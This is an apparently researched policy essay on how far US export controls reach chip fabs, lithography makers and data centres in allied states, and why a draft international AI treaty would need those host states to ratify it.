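# What US Export Controls Leave Out: Chip Factories and Computing Power Inside Allied States, and the AI Treaty Obligations That Need Their Ratification

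## Why an AI agreement depends on what chip-making states do at home

Most proposals for an international agreement on artificial intelligence rely on controlling hardware. Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised processors running for weeks. Those processors are expensive and very hard to make, so governments could in principle count them, limit how many are made and cap the size of the training runs that use them. The United States already shapes much of this trade through export controls. But the key factories and machines, and some of the data centres, are in other countries, chiefly the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan (the allied chip states), and each site operates under the law of the country where it is located (its host state). The United States could secure some parts of an AI agreement through its own rules, but others would need the host states to ratify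 a signed treaty, which means formally accepting it as binding.

A small Taiwanese project shows how an AI model could be trained on chips that never cross a border. In March 2025 Hon Hai, the electronics manufacturer also known as Foxconn, announced a language model called FoxBrain. Hon Hai Research Institute (2025) reported training it on 120 Nvidia H100 processors in about four weeks, starting from Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters. Nvidia helped through a supercomputer called Taipei-1, which Reuters' *Foxconn unveils first large language model* says Nvidia owns and operates in the southern Taiwanese city of Kaohsiung. The institute did not trace the route of the individual chips, but an H100 can reach a Kaohsiung data centre without leaving Taiwan. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) prints the chip's circuits in Taiwan with Dutch machines and joins it to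 Korean memory, and a local firm builds it into a server and sells it to a local customer. The machines and memory cross a border on this route, but the finished chip and the model do not.

Taiwan is adding computing of this kind. In July 2026 Visionbay.ai, a Hon Hai subsidiary, opened a 5-megawatt cluster of Nvidia's newer B300 systems with more than 90 per cent of its capacity already in use, according to Focus Taiwan's *Hon Hai subsidiary begins commercial operations of 5MW AI cluster* (2026). *鴻海亞灣超算啟用 全台最大輝達HGX B300 AI集群營運*, a report by the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN, adds that customers rent the cluster on long leases and that it has passed Nvidia's validation for production-scale training. In September, Focus Taiwan's *MODA project aims to boost private investment in computing power* (2026) reported that the Ministry of Digital Affairs wants private investors to add computing capacity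 equivalent to more than 10,000 GPUs (graphics processors, the most common kind of AI chip) within a year.

### How an AI chip is made, and where

An AI chip starts as a design, usually from an American company such as Nvidia, which does not manufacture its own chips. A factory, or fab, builds billions of transistors, layer by layer, on a polished disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, machines lay down a thin film, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist, project a pattern onto it and etch away whatever the resist no longer protects. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the EUV lithography machines that print with it. In Japan, Tokyo Electron dominates the market for equipment that coats wafers with resist and develops it after exposure, and Japanese chemical firms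 make most of the resist.

The processor depends on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of memory chips stacked on top of one another and wired vertically so that data arrive quickly enough to keep the processor busy. In its annual report for fiscal year 2026, Nvidia names TSMC and Samsung as its wafer makers and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron as its memory suppliers. SK Hynix and Samsung are Korean, while Micron is an American company that makes much of its memory in Japan and Taiwan. TSMC dominates CoWoS, the packaging step that places the processor and memory side by side on a shared silicon base. Contractors such as Hon Hai and Wistron handle assembly and testing.

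*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to verify AI agreements, concludes that if monitoring of chip production failed, a determined group of governments could still halt production, because only a handful of fabs, packaging plants, memory makers and EUV suppliers exist. It assesses only technical feasibility and leaves aside legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions.

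Those frictions begin with which government has authority over a factory. TSMC's fabs in Tainan operate under Taiwanese law, ASML's plant in Veldhoven under Dutch law and SK Hynix's lines in Icheon under Korean law. A company's nationality does not fully determine who has that authority. The US government regulates much of what Micron does, but Micron's factory in Hiroshima needs Japanese permits, and the inspectors who may enter it are Japanese.

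### Permission to ship and duties between states

An export control requires an exporter to get government permission before sending a listed item to certain destinations or users, or for certain uses. The US rules for Nvidia show how specific these controls can be. Since October 2023, the company has needed a US licence to send chips above set performance levels to China and many other countries, including Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. It also needs one to supply a firm elsewhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. In February 2026, it received a licence to send small quantities of its H200 chip to specific Chinese customers. The chips must first enter the United States for inspection, which makes them subject to a 25 per cent import tariff.

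The main American rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), cover more than exports. They apply to some changes of user or use inside a single foreign country, and under the foreign direct product rule the United States also claims authority over certain goods made abroad with American technology. FoxBrain's processors may never have left Taiwan, but that alone would not have exempted them. Still, the controls apply to particular items and what people do with them, so an operator that equips a data centre only with chips outside the EAR does not need American permission.

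A treaty obligation is a duty that a state owes to other states. If it concerns private conduct, the state has to impose it on everyone in its territory, normally through an implementing law. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires each party to forbid anyone on its soil to make such weapons and to back the ban with criminal penalties, regardless of where the chemicals came from or whether anybody meant to export them. Similarly, a treaty duty to report large training runs would oblige a government to collect reports from every operator in the country, whether the operator's chips came from Nvidia, a local designer or a warehouse stocked years earlier.

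Export controls and treaties also differ in who can rely on them. In January 2025 the US government published a rule that would have required licences for Nvidia's data-centre products worldwide, and in May it announced that it would rescind the rule. Chipmakers had to adjust, but no foreign government had a legal claim to keep the rule in place. A treaty party that drops its obligations breaks a promise to the other parties, unless it withdraws by the agreed procedure. This difference matters a great deal to China, which could hardly agree to limit its own AI development in return for a US regulation that Washington can cancel at short notice.

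### Consent and territory

Two rules of international law limit what the United States could do in place of the host states.

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state that has not consented to it. Under Article 35, a non-party takes on a duty only by expressly accepting it in writing. The United States signed the Convention but never ratified it, though the consent rule still binds it as customary law. An agreement between the United States and China to cap chip production would therefore not bind the Netherlands without its consent.

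The one serious alternative to ratification is a binding decision of the UN Security Council, which every UN member must carry out. The Council used this power in 2004, when Resolution 1540 required all states to pass laws keeping weapons of mass destruction out of private hands. A resolution on AI chips could bind the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea in the same way. However, it would pass only if Britain, France and Russia, as well as the two AI powers, chose not to veto it, and Taiwan is not a UN member.

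The other rule concerns jurisdiction. A state may sometimes legislate for conduct abroad, but it may not enforce its law on another state's territory without permission. The classic authority is the *Lotus* case of 1927, about a collision between a French and a Turkish ship. The Permanent Court of International Justice left states wide freedom to apply their laws to events elsewhere but barred them from exercising power on foreign soil unless some rule allowed it. Lawyers today usually require a real link between the legislating state and the conduct, such as the person's nationality or effects within the state. American export law often relies on the American technology inside the product, a link that other governments have not always accepted.

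Congress can make it an offence for a Taiwanese company to resell controlled chips to a banned buyer. US authorities can then fine the company's American subsidiary, seize its assets in California or cut it off from American suppliers, all of which are serious threats to a firm like TSMC. But however strong the US law is, they need Taiwan's agreement to send officers into a Kaohsiung data centre to count processors, copy training records or switch off the power.

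### A draft agreement as a worked example

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California, published a draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Its fifteen articles, published with commentary, are meant to stop anyone building AI far more capable than people until there is a safe way to do it. Scher and colleagues call the text illustrative and its numbers best guesses, and they accept that the political will for it does not yet exist. There are several other proposals, and this one is stricter than most. It is a useful example because the text is complete, so readers can work out who would have to carry out each clause.

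The United States and China would lead the agreement as the only initial members of its Executive Council, which acts by consensus. Each can veto decisions of the technical body that tracks chips and coordinates inspections. The Council can add members, and Scher and colleagues anticipate room for states with particular leverage over AI development, a description that fits the Netherlands or South Korea fairly well. Until it does, amendments take effect once the United States and China agree, and other governments can only submit recommendations, so a government that joined would be accepting future changes it had no vote on.

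Four kinds of duty fall on the parties:

- Production: monitoring of chip and HBM factories, a halt wherever monitoring is not possible, and controls on sales of chips and chip-making machines.
- Declaration: a register of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, the unit being the computing capacity of one H100.
- Training: a ban on the largest runs, and advance reporting and approval for middling ones.
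- Verification: continuous checks at declared sites, with challenge inspections where another party suspects cheating.

A separate article restricts research, including work on better chip fabrication and more efficient AI chips, which is much of what engineers at ASML and TSMC do.

FoxBrain would have fallen under several of these. Its 120 processors are well over the registration threshold. The institute put the computation at 2,688 GPU-days. An H100 performs at most 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, so the run used at most about 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP (floating-point operations, the measure of a training run's size). Real runs commonly achieve 20 to 45 per cent of the theoretical maximum, so the true figure is probably between 5 × 10²² and 10²³. The draft requires reporting from 10²² and bans further training of existing models above 10²³. Taiwan would have had to report this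 modest corporate project in advance. American and Chinese inspectors would also have had to approve it on site, and an American export licence cannot give Chinese officials the right to enter Taiwan.

The wording makes the host state responsible for most of this work. Each party must not permit any entity "within its jurisdiction" to exceed the training limits, and it must ensure that large clusters within its jurisdiction are in declared facilities. Similar language governs research. Scher and colleagues clearly have domestic legislation in mind, since they cite the US Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 and the changes Congress made to the Clean Air Act after ratifying the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances. The production article is less specific. Under it, the technical body coordinates monitoring of fabs, and production "will be halted" where tracking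 is not feasible, but the article does not name who halts it. In Tainan or Icheon, only the local authorities could do so, or the company acting under pressure.

Scher and colleagues expect that American and Chinese influence, access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, sanctions would bring nearly every country into the agreement. They may be right. Treaty law does not rule out such pressure, since Article 52 of the Vienna Convention voids only treaties obtained by the threat or use of force, and the negotiators in 1969 did not include economic coercion. But this pressure is a way to get states to ratify. Saying that American leverage makes ratification unnecessary would be a different and much bolder claim.

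Even a milder agreement than this draft would need someone with lawful authority to let inspectors in. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only this one would gather chips into monitored facilities, and only one other would cap chip production. But seven of the eight would send inspectors on site, and most include a register of where chips are.

Taiwan is the awkward case, because most governments do not recognise it as a state and Beijing would object to its signature. China would presumably maintain that its own ratification already covered the island, but that would not give inspectors access to TSMC's fabs. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the nuclear arrangement, in which Taiwan considers itself bound by the principles of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and admits international inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International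 Atomic Energy Agency. The government in Taipei signed that treaty in 1968 and ratified it in January 1970, before it lost China's seat at the United Nations, and has kept to the terms since, although Scher and colleagues present Taiwan as never having signed. The precedent is a good one, but it began with Taiwan's own consent, so an AI agreement would need a similar formal undertaking from Taipei, backed by Taiwanese law.

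## What US export rules can reach inside another country

The EAR still apply to American goods after they are delivered abroad, and can require a licence even when one company in Kaohsiung transfers a chip to another in the same city. But they do not regulate everything a foreign factory or data centre does with equipment it already has. That limit would repeatedly constrain an American administration that tried to carry out an AI agreement through its own rules.

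### How a foreign item comes under American rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* sets out when an item is "subject to the EAR". The rules can apply because of an item's origin, its American content, how it was made or the nationality of the people involved.

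Origin is the simplest test. Anything of US origin is subject to the EAR wherever it is, so an etching machine that Applied Materials built in Texas remains under American jurisdiction after ten years in a Tainan fab. American technical knowledge is covered too. If a fab in Taiwan reveals controlled US technology to a Chinese national, that counts under the EAR as a reexport to China, and letting the person look at equipment can be enough. Chinese treaty inspectors might therefore need an American licence, as well as Taiwan's permission, to examine some of the machines.

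A foreign product can also come under the EAR because it contains American components. The usual threshold is 25 per cent of the product's value, or 10 per cent for destinations such as Iran and North Korea. Only components that would themselves need a licence for the destination count towards the total, so a Dutch machine bound for Taiwan can contain a lot of American hardware and still stay below the threshold. The threshold is zero for some lithography machines intended for advanced chip production, unless the exporting country has put them on its own control list, as Japan did in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September 2024.

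The foreign direct product rules apply a test based on how a product was made. A product meets it if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a foreign plant that is itself such a product or has a "major component" that is. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so a single qualifying tool on the line can be enough. Practically every advanced fab uses American tools, so a chip with no American parts can still meet this test. Each rule also has its own list of goods and its own destinations or users, and the product must fit both.

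The last test is whether a "US person" is taking part. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under US law and anyone physically in the United States. BIS restricts their help with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and some foreign military-intelligence work, even when no American item is involved. In October 2022 it extended the restrictions to work for advanced chip fabs in China, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers there. BIS can also issue orders barring named people or companies, including foreign ones, from dealing in items subject to the EAR.

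An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence. A box of American pencils in Rotterdam is subject to the EAR, but its owner can nearly always do as he likes with it. Whether a transaction needs a licence depends on the type of item, the destination, the user and the use, and most goods in most places do not need one. BIS can use its jurisdiction to require one, sometimes very quickly. It can inform an individual company that particular foreign-made goods are subject to the EAR and need a licence. If it does so orally, it must follow up with written notice within two working days.

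### Home sales and changes of use

The EAR cover exports from the United States and reexports from one foreign country to another. They also cover in-country transfers, which are changes in an item's end user or end use within the same foreign country.

A change of end user is usually a sale. When a distributor in Seoul sells American AI chips to a Korean cloud company, the chips change hands within South Korea, and BIS can require a licence for that sale just as it could for a shipment from California. If the buyer's ultimate parent is Chinese, BIS already does. There was some doubt about this after the government began to dismantle its January 2025 chip rule, and guidance of 31 May 2026 settled it. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the requirement, which dates from 2023, applies wherever the subsidiary is.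 (D:5 is the EAR's label for the countries under a US arms embargo, China among them.)

A change of end use counts as a transfer even if the chips are never sold or moved. This lets BIS regulate chips in data centres long after delivery. However, the rule does not cover an owner who keeps using equipment for the purpose it was bought for, because that is not a transfer.

### AI chips everywhere, chipmaking machines only towards China

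The two foreign direct product rules that matter most to an AI agreement differ greatly in reach.

The advanced computing rule, § 734.9(h), covers AI chips, the servers that contain them and HBM. It once applied only to goods bound for listed countries or for companies with parent companies there. BIS widened it in January 2025, and in the text of 7 April 2026 it applied to goods "destined to any location worldwide". The wider version is still in force, although BIS rewrote much of its chip policy in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, calls the survival of this scope a major development. An AI chip made in Tainan with American tools is therefore subject to the EAR whether the buyer is in Shanghai, Eindhoven or Tainan.

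The rule for chipmaking equipment, § 734.9(k), also rests on the idea that American technology went into the product or the plant. BIS added it in December 2024 through *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). It applies only to machines going to Macau or a D:5 country, so it does not cover an EUV machine that ASML ships from Veldhoven to Tainan. Even for the destinations it covers, BIS exempted shipments from Japan, the Netherlands and some thirty other countries from the licence requirement, but not shipments from South Korea or Taiwan.

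Under these rules, the United States claims jurisdiction over the chips that TSMC sells in Taiwan but not over most of the foreign machines that make them. This difference is a policy choice, because BIS could copy the worldwide wording from the paragraph on chips into the one on machines.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS has already tried worldwide licensing of AI chips, at least on paper. On 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country but exempted close allies. Companies from the United States and eighteen allied countries and territories, including all four allied chip states, could receive chips in any of those places without an individual licence if they met certain conditions.

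Most other countries each faced a ceiling of 790 million in total processing performance (TPP) through 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s, with extra room for approved data centres. BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.

This came surprisingly close to one element of an AI treaty, a limit on each country's computing power, without a treaty. But it limited only new supply, so it did not affect chips already in a country, and it largely exempted the states where the chips and machines are made. An agreement that also capped computing power in Japan or the Netherlands would have needed much stricter limits.

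The rule also covered AI models. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run a copy of it. BIS created a new category, 4E091, for the weights of unpublished models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and a matching foreign direct product rule, § 734.9(l). BIS treated controlled AI chips as the equipment of a plant and the model as the plant's product. If Taiwanese engineers trained a large enough model in Kaohsiung on controlled chips, the weights would be subject to the EAR, even after fine-tuning.

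Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it had begun to rescind the rule, as Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) reported. The department also told its enforcement staff not to apply it. The rule's text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another eighteen months.

A replacement went to the White House for review on 26 February 2026, but BIS withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether BIS's announcement that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule was itself a rule, which BIS would have had to submit to Congress before it could take effect. On 12 May 2026 the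 GAO decided that it was, and BIS had not submitted it. The GAO said it was too early to rule on the planned repeal. The law firm Pillsbury told clients that the Diffusion Rule was therefore still legally in force, and that they should keep checking their transactions against it because the government has five years to bring a case.

BIS repealed the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) removes the worldwide licence requirement and states that BIS never enforced the rule. Morrison Foerster notes that Category 4E091 is also gone, so the rule on foreign-made weights no longer applies to anything. The worldwide jurisdiction over AI chips remains, as does a licence exception for chip manufacturing.

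The older licence requirements still apply to China, other countries of security concern and companies with Chinese parent companies. In November BIS extended licence requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it fears buyers there will pass chips on. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if the supplier files reports. Sales to an ordinary Dutch, Japanese, Korean or Taiwanese buyer generally need no licence.

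### Training as an end use

On the day the Commerce Department announced the end of the Diffusion Rule, BIS issued a policy statement about chips used to train AI models. Under the statement, training itself can trigger a licence requirement.

BIS (2025) described three situations in which a licence may be required. A seller may need one to supply AI chips to a cloud provider if it knows that the provider will use them to train models for a company headquartered in China or another D:5 country. A provider that already has the chips may need one before using them for such training, because that counts as an in-country transfer. US persons may need one before helping with the training, whoever owns the chips. In each case, the party must also know that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. "Knowledge" under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability,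 so a seller cannot protect itself by not asking.

BIS added that a foreign company training such models could go on the Entity List even if it had broken no rule. The list names foreign parties that need a licence to receive American goods, and a listing could ruin a data centre operator.

The statement shows that BIS can write controls on training inside a foreign country, on chips that have already arrived there. But it falls far short of a treaty limit, because it sets no maximum size for a training run and does not cover a Korean company that trains a model for itself. A Dutch laboratory could train the largest model in the world on American chips without being covered, so long as the model was not destined for a Chinese weapons programme.

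### How far the law would let BIS go

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 defines BIS's legal authority. According to their introduction, the EAR describe only how far BIS has exercised that authority.

The Act covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", whether by Americans or foreigners. It does not specify how much American technology a foreign product must contain to fall under that jurisdiction, so BIS has decided this in its own rules. Courts have rarely examined the limits of this jurisdiction, partly because the Act exempts BIS from most of the usual procedures for challenging a federal agency. An AI agreement would probably strengthen BIS's legal position, since one of the Act's stated purposes is to fulfil the declared international obligations of the United States.

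Many of the gaps in today's controls therefore result from policy choices. BIS does not require licenses for sales of Dutch machines to Taiwan or of Taiwanese chips to Taiwanese buyers, but it could impose that requirement with a rule that takes effect on the day it is published, as the November rule did. Other governments might well dispute its right to do so under international law.

The harder limit is that the Act applies to an item only when it leaves the United States, moves from one foreign country to another, or changes user or use within a foreign country. The Act gives BIS no general power to license manufacturing or computing abroad. BIS can restrict the activities of US persons even when no item is involved, but only those on a closed list, which covers weapons and work for foreign military, security and intelligence services. Ordinary commercial AI training is not on the list.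 To forbid American engineers to work on large training runs in Japan, Washington would probably need new legislation or the President's emergency economic powers.

### From a machine in Veldhoven to a model in Rotterdam

Suppose ASML builds an EUV machine in Veldhoven and sells it to TSMC. TSMC uses it in Tainan to make AI chips for a Taiwanese design company, which sells servers full of these chips to a data centre in Kaohsiung. The data centre rents out part of its capacity, trains a model on the rest and sends the model to a partner in Rotterdam. No American or Chinese company buys or sells any of the finished products, so this is close to the hardest case for US rules to reach.

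The EAR does not cover building the machine, because assembly in Veldhoven is not an export, a reexport or a transfer. But ASML makes the EUV light source in San Diego, and every shipment of American parts to the Netherlands is an export. BIS could require a licence for those parts and approve only enough for a fixed number of machines a year. That would limit production fairly well once ASML had used up its stock, though the EAR still wouldn't stop the Dutch factory from building any machine it had the parts for.

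The equipment rule does not currently cover the machine's shipment from the Netherlands to Taiwan, and the machine's American content is unlikely to reach 25 per cent once parts that need no licence for Taiwan are excluded. BIS could cover such shipments by extending the equipment rule worldwide. Once the machine is installed, American control depends on what it still needs from outside, such as software keys. BIS treats the renewal of a key like a new supply of the software or hardware it unlocks, so if a licence requirement arises after delivery, the next renewal needs a licence. Spare parts subject to the EAR provide similar control, at least until the fab has stockpiled enough of them.

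When TSMC starts a production run, there is no transaction to regulate, because it already has the tools, wafers and chemicals. If the designer were Chinese, the EAR would already cover the design files it sent to TSMC, but here the designer is Taiwanese. BIS could try to write a rule that treats switching American tools to AI chip production as a new end use. That rule might cover a fab that had previously made phone processors, but it would be a poor fit for one that had made AI chips from the start and wanted to make more.

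American licences sometimes affect production indirectly. When BIS made it possible to export H200-class chips to China in January 2026, its policy in the Federal Register required exporters to certify that the sales would not divert foundry capacity from American customers. This condition affects how TSMC's capacity is used, but the exporter makes the certification, and TSMC has no obligation to the US government under it.

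Local sales are different, because the goods get a new user inside Taiwan when TSMC hands over the finished chips and again when the design company sells its servers. The advanced computing rule makes these goods subject to the EAR. BIS also presumes that an advanced logic chip leaving a fab or packaging plant is a controlled AI chip designed for data centres unless the company can rebut this. In April 2026 BIS (2026) extended a deadline in the rules for this presumption, and in November it reduced the ways designers from countries where AI chips need a licence can avoid it. These sales need no licence now because the buyers are Taiwanese. To change that, BIS would need only to restore a worldwide licence requirement without the exception for allies. A treaty quota on new chips for Taiwan could therefore operate through American licences, even for chips that never left the island.

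The data centre's operator needs no permission to run the chips, because it bought them for computing and uses them for that. BIS sets conditions for some data centres that it approves in advance, but this operator never needed approval. A later rule could cover renewals of any software keys that are subject to the EAR. That would matter a good deal if the servers could not run without the keys, but very little otherwise.

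Until recently, US export controls did not cover renting out the chips. BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that could not buy the chips could therefore rent them in Kaohsiung. Some members of Congress doubted that the 2018 Act covered such rentals. In September 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the Act to remote access, but the bill lapsed in the Senate.

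BIS (2026) announced the November 2026 rule as a way to close this gap, and the rule closes much of it by requiring a licence for the chips, but not for the rental itself. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 760 H100s at 15,800 TPP each, to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another D:5 country. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work between them. An operator that starts such a service later also needs a licence for the change of use, even if it took no part in the original sale. Retail and social media recommendation systems are exempt.

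The FoxBrain run on 120 H100s used about a sixth of the threshold, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require registration of clusters about fifty times smaller than the threshold. The November rule also depends on who the customer is, so the Kaohsiung operator could rent 100,000 chips to a Dutch company without asking BIS. An amendment could extend the rule to Dutch and Taiwanese customers, but it would then interfere with much ordinary business.

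Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers at this scale have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". For arrangements that began lawfully, the threat is therefore the loss of later supplies. BIS may believe that it could also punish the existing arrangements, since it makes several statements about their legality that Morrison Foerster considers contestable. Threatening to withhold future shipments is legally safer, but it works only on operators who want them.

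Current controls do not cover training the model in this example, because the operator trains for itself and has no link to weapons or military intelligence. Following the pattern of the policy statement, BIS could write a new control that made training above a given number of FLOP an end use that requires a licence, for any company in the world. Suppliers would then need a licence to provide chips for such a run, and operators would need one to switch their chips to it from other work. It is less clear whether the control would reach an operator that bought its chips to train models and now wants to train a bigger one. BIS could argue that crossing the threshold is a change of end use. The operator could reply that it is still using the chips as it told the seller it would, only for longer. The operator's argument seems stronger on the ordinary meaning of the words, but a company that depends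 on Nvidia for its next order might not want to test it.

Sending the weights to Rotterdam moves controlled technology across a border only if BIS lists them. The Diffusion Rule would have listed the weights of a large enough model, with an exception for allies, but FoxBrain was more than 400 times below the threshold. No such listing has existed since 19 November, and the Taiwanese company can send its model to Rotterdam without a licence. BIS could restore the category, lower its threshold and drop the exception. Even then, the EAR do not cover software or technology published without restriction, so a company could take its weights outside the rules by posting them on the internet. And if the operator kept the weights in Kaohsiung and let its Dutch partner query the model from Rotterdam, no listed item would cross a border.

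## Limits on producing chips and chip-making machines

American export law does little to restrict a fab from making chips with machines and materials it already has. A treaty limit on production would have to restrict exactly that, so the United States would find it hard to secure such a limit by itself.

Article VI of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of AI chips from the fabrication of their processors and HBM, through testing, packaging and assembly, until they are in a declared data centre. A factory without workable tracking would have to stop making AI chips until the treaty's technical body accepted its arrangements. If a company closed a monitored factory or converted it to other work, the technical body would oversee the change before monitoring ended.

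The rules for chipmaking machines are stricter than those for chips. Sales of AI chips within or between member countries have a presumption of approval, but sales of the machines that make them do not and require the Executive Council's consensus, even when buyer and seller are in the same country. As long as the United States and China are the only Council members, China could block an ASML delivery to Tainan, and either government could stop Tokyo Electron from supplying a fab in Hokkaido. Scher and colleagues justify the stricter rule by arguing that an AI chip is useful for a few years, while a machine can produce chips for many more, and a country might join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw. Sales of chips or machines to countries outside the treaty have a presumption of denial.

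The Council may also cap the number of AI chips made each year, leaving room to replace old ones and expand modestly. If monitoring proved impossible, Scher and colleagues would consider banning new AI chips altogether, though someone would still have to check that fabs weren't making them. The draft leaves the definitions of "AI chip" and "AI chip production facility" to unwritten annexes. These definitions would matter a great deal because a fab can make AI chips and phone processors with the same machines.

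### What each host state could make

The Netherlands makes EUV machines but has no leading-edge fab. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* records sales of 48 EUV machines that year, up from 44 in 2024. In July 2026, the company said it had capacity to make around 65 standard EUV machines that year (ASML 2026). It plans to raise capacity by 30 per cent for 2027 and is studying a similar increase for 2028, which would take it past 100 machines a year. ASML had sold roughly 300 EUV machines by the end of 2025, so if both increases go ahead, three years of output at full capacity would nearly double the number in the world.

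ASML can also make about 130 deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines this year. DUV is an older technology that leading-edge fabs still need for many layers. ASML plans to expand this capacity at the same pace, but Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026) reported that supply would fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028. Customers are already trying to place orders for 2029 and 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML struggling to keep up with demand for chipmaking equipment*.

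Taiwan makes most of the world's AI processors. Scher and colleagues put TSMC's share of the most advanced logic chips at around 90 per cent and note that most AI chips use versions of its five-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants support. TSMC also makes three-nanometre chips in Tainan, where outside estimates put capacity at well over 100,000 wafers a month in late 2025. It began volume production of two-nanometre chips in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung at the end of that year. Packaging has been the tighter constraint. TSMC does not publish its CoWoS packaging capacity, but most estimates for the end of 2025 were around 70,000 to 80,000 wafers a month, with forecasts of more than 100,000 by the end of 2026.

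South Korea dominates memory production. SK Hynix and Samsung supplied roughly four-fifths of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, and outside estimates put each company's HBM capacity at around 150,000 wafers a month or somewhat more. Samsung also makes advanced processors at Hwaseong and Pyeongtaek, and started volume production of two-nanometre chips in late 2025. Its contract chipmaking business is far smaller than TSMC's, but it can make processors and HBM and package them together entirely within South Korea.

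Japan is strongest in equipment and materials. Besides Tokyo Electron's coating machines, it has Lasertec, the only supplier of certain inspection tools for EUV masks (the plates that hold the circuit pattern), and Disco, which dominates the market for tools that grind and cut wafers. Japan's capacity to make AI processors is still mostly at the planning stage. Rapidus, a company backed by the Japanese government, opened a two-nanometre pilot line in Hokkaido in 2025 and aims for volume production in 2027. TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto makes chips of 12 nanometres and above, mainly for cars, cameras and industrial equipment. In February 2026, TSMC said it intended to make three-nanometre chips at its second Kumamoto fab, which is under construction.

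None of the four could make a leading AI chip using only domestic inputs. But a production limit has to deal with fabs that already have their machines. Taiwan and South Korea have hundreds of these machines between them, and Japan will have more by the end of the decade.

### What a cut-off does to a working fab

Washington could stop a fab from receiving new American machines, and with broader rules it could block many foreign ones. BIS already places similar limits on Korean and Taiwanese companies' plants in China. In August 2025 it said it would license what those plants needed to keep operating, but not expansions or upgrades, and it then gave Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC annual approvals for 2026. This is probably the closest existing model for an American limit on a foreign fab. It restricts what a plant can install but does not cap how many AI chips the plant produces.

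The difference matters because a fab can make more AI chips without expanding. TSMC told investors that AI accelerators brought in a high-teens percentage of its revenue in 2025, so most of its revenue still came from other products. If TSMC moved lines from phone processors to AI chips, it would need new masks, more HBM and more packaging, but it might not need new lithography machines.

By a rough calculation, one current standard EUV machine could handle the EUV layers for nearly two million working processors the size of an H100 each year. The machine processes up to 220 wafers an hour, according to ASML's annual report. At half that rate, it would make about 960,000 exposures a year. A five-nanometre process uses about 15 EUV exposures per wafer, so one machine could handle some 64,000 wafers a year. Each wafer has room for about 60 of these processors, and the estimate assumes that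 half of them work.

The true figure could be half that, and shortages of high-bandwidth memory or packaging might keep a fab's output well below it. Still, Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of only 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so a decision about how to use a handful of machines could break a cap.

Upgrading installed machines also increases output. ASML shipped some of its newest EUV machines before they could run at full speed, then upgraded them at customers' sites. A treaty limit based only on the number of machines would not cover this extra capacity. Article VI controls the "sale or transfer" of equipment, which may or may not include a software change that makes an installed machine faster.

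Parts and servicing give outsiders more control over machines already in place. ASML earned €8.2 billion from servicing and upgrades in 2025, a quarter of its sales. In an EUV machine, a laser vaporises 50,000 droplets of tin every second to produce light, and tin gradually builds up on the mirror that collects the light, so the mirror needs replacing. ASML makes the light source in San Diego, so American rules can restrict some of the parts that EUV machines need most often.

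How long a fab would last without this support is hard to estimate, because no leading-edge fab has ever lost all of it. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, reports that DUV immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, often from ASML's own engineers. But a machine that misses a service does not necessarily stop. It may print more slowly or produce more defective chips, and the owner's engineers may manage some of the work themselves.

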